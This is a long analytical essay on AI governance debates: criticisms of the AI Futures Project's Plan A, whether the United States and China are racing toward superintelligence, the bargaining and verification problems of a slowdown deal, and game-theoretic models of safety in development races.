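Buterin is unsure how fast AI will develop. In comments on Plan A that TheZvi quotes, he says he would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the plan's position if he expected superintelligence by 2030. He promotes d/acc, a programme that includes pandemic resistance, secure hardware and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should), because he thinks this work is worth doing in either case. TheZvi agrees but thinks it would not be enough against superintelligence.

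Buterin also argues that a pause would concentrate power if a few powerful governments could stop only their enemies' computers. He prefers Plan A's threat to data centres because, if it worked, it would stop everyone's computers. Someone who distrusts governments can therefore still judge one agreement better than another.

### Krier's criticism of Plan A

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, published nine objections to Plan A in July 2026. His main objection is that the plan fixes too much in advance. He argues that governments usually write strategies that keep their options open, while Plan A lays out steps from first principles for something as large as the world economy. He compares this to central planning and prefers the trial and error by which societies have usually adapted.

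The AI Futures Project answered him point by point in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). It argues that the opposite of his claim is true, because Plan A would give researchers about ten more years to test AI systems and regulators more time to learn from mistakes. Without a slowdown, developers would have at most a few months to try different approaches to alignment. Outsiders would also learn more under the plan, because companies would have to publish their research.

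Plan A leaves room to experiment with alignment but commits governments early to chip controls and a ceiling on what AI can do, whereas Krier wants room to experiment with the institutions themselves. But the plan may be more flexible than he suggests. In the discussion below its reply, the AI Futures Project says that the plan doesn't depend on full publication of research and that weaker transparency rules would also be compatible with it.

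The project listed several of Krier's statements as misrepresentations of Plan A. Two days later it softened its tone and removed two of them from the list, including his claim that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit. Several of his other objections are about governments and incentives and do not depend on how soon superintelligence arrives.

| Krier's objection | The project's reply | If superintelligence arrives within a few years |
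|---|---|---|
| Plan A gives governments powers they could abuse, and its checks are better at detecting cheating than abuse. | The US president already has great power over AI companies, and publishing research would spread power more widely. | The objection still holds, because control over AI would be worth even more to a government that abused it. |
| The plan assumes very fast adoption of AI and economic growth of 50 per cent in 2032. | The project has published detailed reasons for expecting both. | Growth could still be much slower, but the case for preventing a loss of control would remain. |
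| Companies that must publish their algorithms have less reason to invent new ones. | This is intended, because nobody can take back a dangerous algorithm. | The loss of invention is still a cost, but it also buys time. |
| Rivalry would continue as a more dangerous contest between states. | Countries would have the means to slow down together. | The objection still holds, because it concerns what governments want. |
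| Advanced AI need not be a single agent with drives of its own. | The scenario has many AIs with different goals. | Krier may still be right, since fast progress doesn't determine what kind of AI people build. |

Krier also argues that people learn to make a technology safe by developing it. If researchers had stopped at GPT-2, a much weaker language model from 2019, they would know far less about today's systems. The project agrees and says this is why Plan A lets AI reach roughly the level of top human experts before a long pause. Krier and the project still disagree about whether lessons from those systems would apply to superintelligence.

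Trial and error also requires mistakes that people can survive. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Investors had lost money, but the market had survived. Krier accepts precautions for a narrow set of risks, such as those in biosecurity. The same reasoning would justify precautions against superintelligence if one failure could be permanent. Krier doesn't include superintelligence among those risks because he doubts that it would arrive as a sudden, uncontrollable leap.

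### How much time adaptation needs

Adaptation takes time because people have to notice a problem, agree on its cause and change what they do. If each round of this takes eighteen months, the six-year transition that Lifland estimates for Plan A would allow four rounds of correction. The transition of about one year that he expects under Plan D would end before the first round finished.

In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself recursively within two to ten years, causing a profound jump in its abilities. It also disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. Scott Alexander adds in *Introducing Plan A* that reacting to problems as they arise would be inadequate even without the time pressure, because regulators need to know what they are aiming for.

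Institutions can sometimes move much faster than usual. TheZvi points out that during the Covid pandemic, governments closed businesses and paid out trillions of dollars, which would have seemed impossible a few months earlier. He also thinks more planning in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable. Someone who favours adaptation can accept this and prepare emergency measures without yet deciding whether to use them.

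The two camps tried to narrow their differences in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote together for Asterisk (November 2025), but they still disagreed about whether progress would accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research. One new product is unlikely to settle this. After GPT-5 disappointed many users, Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that anyone who came to agree with them for that reason might have misunderstood their thesis. By the same reasoning, an impressive test score does not refute their thesis, which is about how AI changes society.

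Buterin proposes that the two sides agree in advance on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as a super-pandemic, unemployment above 25 per cent or an incident involving killer drones. People who expect AI to remain normal could accept the bargain because they doubt such events will happen, while those who fear superintelligence would expect the conditions to be met. Each event would work like a signpost in assumption-based planning, except that the two sides would have already committed to responding to it.

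TheZvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, since developers have repeatedly passed points that people once considered obvious warning signs. An AI company would also have more money and influence by the time it had to slow down. Mass unemployment might come too late as a trigger if the main danger began inside a laboratory, because it would appear only after AI had spread through the economy. A test of how much research AI can do unaided would give an earlier warning, but people who expect AI's effects to be slow would have less reason to accept the result as proof they were wrong.

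## Whether the United States and China are racing, and whether each would prefer a deal

Even if Americans agreed on what should trigger a slowdown, many would object that China would not slow down. Aschenbrenner expects China to race once its leaders understand AGI. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect it to sabotage an American bid for dominance, and the AI Futures Project expects it to accept a deal because it is losing the race. All three predictions depend on Chinese leaders seeing superintelligence, now or soon, as a prize or threat of the highest importance.

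"China is racing" can mean four different things:

1. China competes with the United States in AI.
2. Its leaders aim to build superintelligence.
3. They think that a lead of a few months would be decisive.
4. They would change course if the United States did.

The first claim can be true while the other three are false. The second and third matter to more than one strategy. A government that expected AI to spread as slowly as electricity would have little reason to race or to let American inspectors into its data centres. Evidence that weakens the case for racing can therefore also weaken the case that China would sign Plan A.

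### What Chinese leaders appear to want

China is clearly competing in AI. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that more than 100 million people a day use ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, and that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations. But China would produce the same figures whether it wanted superintelligence or only better factories and more exports.

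Most of the evidence suggests that China isn't pursuing superintelligence. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to get industries to use AI, mainly to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". But this wording is ambiguous, because the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and an official who uses it may just mean software that works in many industries.

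The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies have much less to spend than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. American export controls also limit the chips Chinese companies can buy, so their low spending doesn't prove a lack of ambition. These constraints don't explain as easily why the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, since a country with few chips has more reason to pool them if it wants one very large training run.

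China's chip purchases also suggest that it is planning for a long contest. The United States allows Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best, under licence. Graylin notes that Beijing makes its companies seek approval before they buy any, and that remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that Nvidia had sold none. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still saw a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing expected to win or lose everything within three years, it would probably take every chip it could get. It seems instead to see depending on an American supplier as a weakness in a longer contest.

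However, Chinese companies could also use advanced chips in other countries' data centres, so the small number of H200 orders doesn't show that they wanted little compute. All this evidence is also limited to what is visible to outsiders, and published plans and purchase records would reveal little about a secret programme.

### Whether they think a short lead is decisive

China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Countries profited from all three for decades, and no country won outright. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that adding compute to language models will produce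 AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for AGI research in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. If Chinese leaders accept this view, they won't expect a rival to pull far ahead in a few months just by building data centres.

The armed forces may see things differently. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who says the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. But an army can want to act faster in battle without believing that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest.

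Graylin thinks that belief would be wrong anyway, and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI has no finish line and that the leader's progress helps its followers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but competitors learned that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI might produce a more lasting lead, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it. If Chinese leaders accept their argument, they will probably be in no hurry, even if it turns out to be wrong.

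### Whether China would follow an American slowdown

The fourth claim has the least evidence for or against it, because the United States has never offered China a slowdown. China has responded to American chip controls by developing its own chips, and it threatened countermeasures when Washington tightened the controls in November 2026. But these are reactions to pressure, and we can't infer from them how China would react to restraint.

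American behaviour may affect the debate over AI inside China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said at one meeting that this line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. If so, a different American policy might help them. But this is one remark at one conference, and it doesn't show how much influence those people have.

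### What the United States is racing towards

American statements about a race are much blunter. Donald Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is now the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the remark may refer to chatbots and drones as much as to machines that far exceed humans. It is therefore not necessarily an endorsement of Aschenbrenner.

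Trump's officials have also meant different things by winning. The AI Action Plan predicts that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. David Sacks, while he was the White House adviser on AI, said victory meant the world running on American technology. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, comes closer to sharing Aschenbrenner's urgency. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

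The evidence of a race to AGI is strongest for American companies, which are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres largely to build it. The evidence is mixed for the American government and weakest for the Chinese leadership. Chinese leaders may change their minds, but a strategy that depends on this should include an explanation of what would persuade them and how soon.

### The claim that China would accept Plan A

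In an exchange with the AI Futures Project, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn gave three reasons to doubt that falling behind would lead China to sign Plan A. The American lead, which 1a3orn puts at about eight months, may shrink. It may also be too small to give the United States dominance. Even if it is large enough, Chinese leaders may not realise this in time. They govern a rising and confident country that leads the United States in batteries, solar panels, industrial robots and electricity, so it would take a great deal to persuade them that they faced ruin unless they signed one of the most invasive agreements in history.

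Kokotajlo concedes in his reply that his account of why China would want a deal would be significantly weaker if China caught up, or didn't see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he says the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because whoever falls behind is usually keener to sign.

Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 and the two countries can either share them or race. A race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise the winner takes everything, and both countries think the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49 to the United States and 0.7 × 0.3 × 100 = 21 to China. Any deal that gives the United States between 49 and 79, and China the rest, is better for both than racing. This set of deals is called the bargaining range.

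Plan A's shares of compute, 35 per cent for the United States and 20 per cent for China, come to a split of about 64 to 36 if we ignore everyone else's. A share of compute is not the same as a share of the benefits, but 64 is a convenient figure to test:

| What the two sides believe | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | US shares that suit both | Is 64 in the range? |
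|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the United States a 70% chance of winning | 49 | 21 | 49 to 79 | Yes |
| The United States gives itself 70%, and China gives itself 60% | 49 | 42 | 49 to 58 | No |
| Both give the United States a 30% chance | 21 | 49 | 21 to 51 | No |
| Each gives itself 75% | 52.5 | 52.5 | None | No |

Kokotajlo's reply fits the third row. When China is ahead and both sides know it, a deal is still possible, and the range of terms both would accept is just as wide. But China would no longer accept a split designed for an American lead, so Plan A's negotiators could not simply keep the same agreement and swap the roles.

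Confidence on both sides hurts the prospects for a deal more than a change of leader does. Let s be the chance that a race avoids disaster, and let p₁ and p₂ be each side's estimate of its own chance of winning. A deal that suits both exists only if s(p₁ + p₂) is no more than 1. If the two sides agree on the odds, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, and any risk of disaster leaves room for a deal. In the last row they add up to 1.5, so even a 30 per cent risk of disaster leaves no room for one. There might also be no deal if only one side thought disaster unlikely. If China gave itself a 60 per cent chance of winning and put the risk of disaster at just 5 per cent, it would want at least 57, while the United States would still want 49.

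The example also assumes that the loser gets nothing, which is what Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project fear. Chinese leaders who think of AI as a kind of electricity would expect to do reasonably well in second place, so they would demand more before signing a deal. They would also see foreign inspectors and vulnerable data centres as drawbacks.

### What verification can and cannot do

A critic of Plan A might say that the engineering for inspections is irrelevant, because verification cannot create a bargain if the terms suit only one side. In the first row of the table, China can get 21 by racing, so it will refuse a US offer of 15 however good the inspections are.

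But verification can make a deal acceptable when both sides would like it if they could trust each other. Suppose the deal gives the United States 52, and it fears a 20 per cent chance that China will cheat and leave it with nothing. The offer is then worth about 42, less than the 49 it expects from racing. Reliable inspections would bring the value back up to 52. However, they must not burden either side by more than the deal is worth to it, and China might find American access to its data centres a very heavy burden.

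1a3orn makes the related objection that Plan A contains "only half of a deal". The plan has detailed rules for watching and destroying compute but hardly any for settling disagreements about how to use it. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the work and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. As 1a3orn says, an agreement is supposed to replace such contests with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization does for trade disputes.

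A promised share of 36 is worth less if a stronger partner can reopen the terms every year, which affects whether China would sign. Kokotajlo answers that the authors debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He adds that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. 1a3orn doubts that a better design exists, because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. Existing treaties show that rivals can sometimes agree on procedures, but few have put so much of each side's economy at risk.

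The table is a reason to look for an agreement that requires less of each side. A government that doesn't want superintelligence gives up very little by renouncing it, so China might accept a narrow agreement, such as a ban on AI research with no human supervision, more readily than a plan to share the world's compute. Compliance would still need to be checked.

### Who decides for each state

The table assigns its figures to the United States and China as whole countries, but in practice nobody in either country holds them. American decisions about chip exports in November 2026 show how misleading it can be to treat a state as one rational actor.

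Megaspeed is a Singapore company through which Chinese firms have used Nvidia's chips. On 13 November, Bessent said that the Treasury, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had all wanted for months to put it on an export control list. *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department, which "has the pen", had not acted. It also cites a *New York Times* report that Lutnick, who runs the department, had resisted tighter limits on sales to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of spying for China. Megaspeed said it took its duties under export control law extremely seriously.

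Trump had his own reason for delay. Before a trip to Shenzhen, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. On 16 November, four days after Huang's resignation, the Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese use of advanced American chips in other countries. Exporters now need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies based in the United States are exempt.

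Even the limit was unclear. On 13 November, Bessent said Trump wanted China to receive nothing above Nvidia's H100. A week later he described the H200, a more advanced chip, as the best that China could buy with a licence. A Chinese official could have concluded from all this that Washington was determined to stop China, that it cared more about Nvidia's sales, or that it wanted a pleasant summit, and each of these was true of somebody in Washington.

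Companies also disagree about export controls. Nvidia has called them "misguided" and says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Both say they are helping the United States win, but both also have a commercial interest in their position, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic trains models that compete with Chinese ones.

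China is less centralised than many Americans suppose. Graylin describes companies that put far more effort into competing with one another than into coordinating against the United States. Alibaba publishes its models to attract cloud customers, while DeepSeek does so to attract researchers. Graylin says neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had invented until the company became famous in January 2025. But the Chinese state can direct companies when it considers an issue important, and it has recently pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips.

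A deal may therefore suit a country as a whole and still fail because it doesn't suit Congress, the Commerce Department or a company with a lot to lose. Treating each country as a single actor is much more reasonable for a decision that one leader can make alone in a crisis, such as whether to order a strike, than for Plan A, which would need many agencies and companies to cooperate for more than ten years.

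### The dialogue since September 2026

The two governments have at least started to talk about AI. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says that Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round of talks in the United States in September 2026. After Xi visited Washington that month, the two sides announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue".

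Bessent explained the purpose on 10 November. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings, but said they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Washington announced the new chip rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

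At that meeting Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. China's account of the meeting contains nothing about limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

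The idea has a precedent. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more operations but is vaguer. It is unclear whether an officer who approves a whole campaign that machines then carry out would count as "involved".

These talks support the claim that China will cooperate on some dangers, but they are much weaker evidence that the two countries would agree to a slowdown. The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods don't require either country to train fewer models or reveal where its chips are, so each can agree to them and still try to win. Trump said after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Any agreement like Plan A would have to put at least that much value at risk.

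Beijing may also like talks because they postpone decisions. In Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese specialist on China, says Xi's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", though he was describing the whole relationship, including trade. For AI, the obvious test of this is whether the agenda moves from sharing information to accepting limits. The two sides scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in December.

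### Whether forecasts help to create the race

Some critics describe *Situational Awareness* as performative, meaning that it helps to bring about what it predicts. Arbel and Tokson argue that race talk in general does this, because it leads each country to invest more, and each then takes the other's investment as proof that the race is real. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to make itself safer makes the other feel less safe.

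For a forecast to cause a race, US officials have to read it, believe it and change policy because of it. China then has to notice the change and respond by racing. People who say that a forecast caused a race often have evidence for only one or two of these steps.

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. The scenario was meant as a warning about racing, but Vance did not draw that conclusion. Asked about a pause, he worried that China would not pause too and that Americans would "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Politicians may remember the scenario's rivalry rather than its warning. We can't tell from the interview whether it changed his mind or he had always thought this.

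The best evidence offered for the influence of *Situational Awareness* is its timing. In November 2024, five months after it appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. The recommendation closely resembles the essay's argument, but the idea was older. Transformer cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was a sales pitch. To show that the essay influenced the commission, we would need something like a draft that cited Aschenbrenner or a commissioner who said the essay had been decisive.

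Some of the policies also predate the essay. The Biden administration introduced its broad chip controls in October 2022, about twenty months before Aschenbrenner published. The influence of research groups that took advanced AI very seriously is better documented, since several officials who worked on the controls had come from them. The ideas these officials brought into government probably mattered more than any one document.

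If *Situational Awareness* were strongly self-fulfilling, its political predictions should also have come true, but Dubach found that most had not. The essay may have had more effect on investors. Soon after publishing it, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. He stands to gain if other people act on his forecast, which is a reason to check his claims carefully but not evidence that they are false.

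Company lobbying is easier to document. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on AI safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". In its advice to the Trump administration on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz has raised over $100 million.

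Companies in these examples cited the race when asking for things they wanted anyway, but the examples don't show that the argument persuaded politicians, who had other reasons to favour light regulation and some of whom sincerely feared China. Stronger evidence of its influence would be an official who changed position after hearing the argument or adopted a company's wording.

The Cold War "missile gap" is the usual precedent. In the late 1950s many American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and intelligence forecasts had suggested that it might soon have hundreds. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead but still went on to build a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a huge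 force of its own.

The precedent shows that a false belief about a rival can last for years in politics and affect spending. It doesn't show that forecasts alone cause arms races, since the Soviet Union was hostile and Nikita Khrushchev had boasted about his missiles. A mistaken belief about Chinese leaders' aims could last longer, because satellites could count Soviet launchers but can't show whether those leaders want superintelligence.

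### What would settle the question

If Beijing pooled Chinese companies' compute in one programme, paid for enormous training runs with no commercial use, or stopped Alibaba and DeepSeek from publishing their best models, that would be good evidence that it wanted superintelligence. Approving a large number of H200 purchases would suggest urgency, particularly if it damaged China's own chip makers. If Beijing did none of this even after China had plenty of chips, it would be much harder to argue that only a shortage was holding it back.

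The United States could test the fourth claim by making a small, reversible offer, such as a six-month fixed cap on the share of compute that leading companies in both countries use for AI research, with limited inspections on both sides. If China agreed and its laboratories kept to the cap, that would be better evidence of a willingness to slow down than summit statements. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because China might object to the inspections, the size of the cap or the whole idea. Negotiators would have to find out which, perhaps by offering different terms in private.

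The same talks could show whether there is a bargaining range. Each side would need to say what it would accept, who would inspect its data centres and how the two would settle disputes. Governments exaggerate their demands when they bargain, so a first refusal would prove little. But if China still refused after the United States offered better terms than Plan A's and inspections both sides could tolerate, that would be strong evidence against the claim that China would sign because it is behind.

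## Whether a lead or a pledge makes developers more careful

If China refused every deal, the United States could still slow down alone, provided it was far enough ahead. Aschenbrenner's plan and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* both rely on this. A lead gives a developer time for safety work, but whether the developer uses the time that way depends on what it would gain by going faster. Researchers have built mathematical models of this choice since 2013. In 2026 several companies paused some of their work or promised to be more careful, so we can compare the models with what companies did.

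### The first model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

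A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, all the teams have similar abilities, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by skimping on safety.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning would be worth about s − Δ to the second team. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

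This supports the claim that a leader will use its lead to improve safety, but a small lead improves it very little. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader's AI is safe only 20 per cent of the time. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead would raise this to 40 per cent.

The model also has a surprising result about information. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

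| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, or leaves it at zero, in every column. Teams are safest when they don't know their own capability, because a weak team then has no special reason to cut corners. A team that knows its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, but it can make one less likely when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot.

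Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, which limits how far their information result can be used to argue against inspections. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model, if one state's performance exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, and 88 per cent when m is 10.

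In this version, openness reduces competition between states that learn they are far apart, but leads states that learn they are close to cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive. Anyone who cites the 2013 result against openness therefore has to show that a small advantage would settle the race. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could settle it, so openness is riskier on his premises than on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

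### What the laggard does

A lead makes it practical to be careful only if the rival doesn't take advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that can deploy a risky technology immediately or wait until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it deploys immediately because this is its only chance of winning. Under those conditions, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, so a policy that turned a tie into a narrow lead could make a disaster more likely.

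Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can offset some of its own benefit. When a technology becomes safer, states may deploy more powerful versions of it, as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. A leader that used its lead for safety research and shared the results might therefore reduce the risk by less than it expected.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on laggards. Pairs of participants played a game in which a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found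 no difference.

They then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The evidence that a lead makes people careful was weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, being further ahead was associated with safer play, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis excluded first-round choices. For players who had just chosen the unsafe option, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

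### When a race is a prisoner's dilemma

An invented example shows how much enmity affects whether developers are careful. Two equally capable developers each choose to be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast developer beats a careful one 80 per cent of the time. A careful winner causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time, and a fast winner 30 per cent. The developers value the outcomes as the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model do.

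If a developer is fast and its rival is careful, the developer wins safely with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the rival wins safely with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The developer's expected value is 0.56 + 0.19(1 − e), or 0.75 − 0.19e. The other combinations work in the same way:

| Choices | Value to the developer | If e = 0.1 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.95 − 0.475e | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
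| The developer is fast and the rival is careful | 0.75 − 0.19e | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| The developer is careful and the rival is fast | 0.75 − 0.56e | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Both are fast | 0.70 − 0.35e | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

Against a careful rival, care is the better choice if e is below about 0.70. Against a fast rival, it is better only if e is below about 0.24. There are therefore three kinds of race:

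- When e is below 0.24, each developer should be careful whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma.
- When e is between 0.24 and 0.70, both careful and both fast are equilibria, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.
- When e is above 0.70, each should be fast whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were careful. Only this case is a prisoner's dilemma.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term "prisoner's dilemma" in its headline, while a blog post called *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that label and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the danger. Whether the label fits depends on quantities like those in the example, so anyone who uses it should be able to say what they think those quantities are.

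The label also affects which remedies could work. When e is 0.5, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 49 per cent chance that its rival will be. A credible promise or a good inspection might provide that confidence. When e is 0.9, even certainty that its rival will be careful isn't enough, because the developer still does better by being fast. An agreement would have to change the payoffs, for example by punishing haste or sharing the winner's profits.

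For a company that cares only about profit and would earn nothing in second place, a rival's safe success and a catastrophe are both worth zero, so its enmity, e, is 1. It would be strange for a person to consider the first nearly as bad as the second, so employees and executives may have much lower enmity than the company's financial incentives suggest.

The other numbers matter too. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 60 per cent of the time, care would be the best choice at every level of enmity up to 1. If haste caused a disaster only 10 per cent of the time, both developers would rush whenever enmity was above 0.14. Developers act on the risk they perceive, so two companies that underestimate the danger can end up in a prisoner's dilemma that better information would have prevented.

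In some models, danger does even less to restrain developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. This might happen if somebody is bound to deploy the technology and it is equally dangerous in anyone's hands. A developer then faces the same risk whether it goes first or second, so it may as well go first. The conclusion is much weaker if a careful winner is safer than a hasty one, as in the example, or if everyone might wait.

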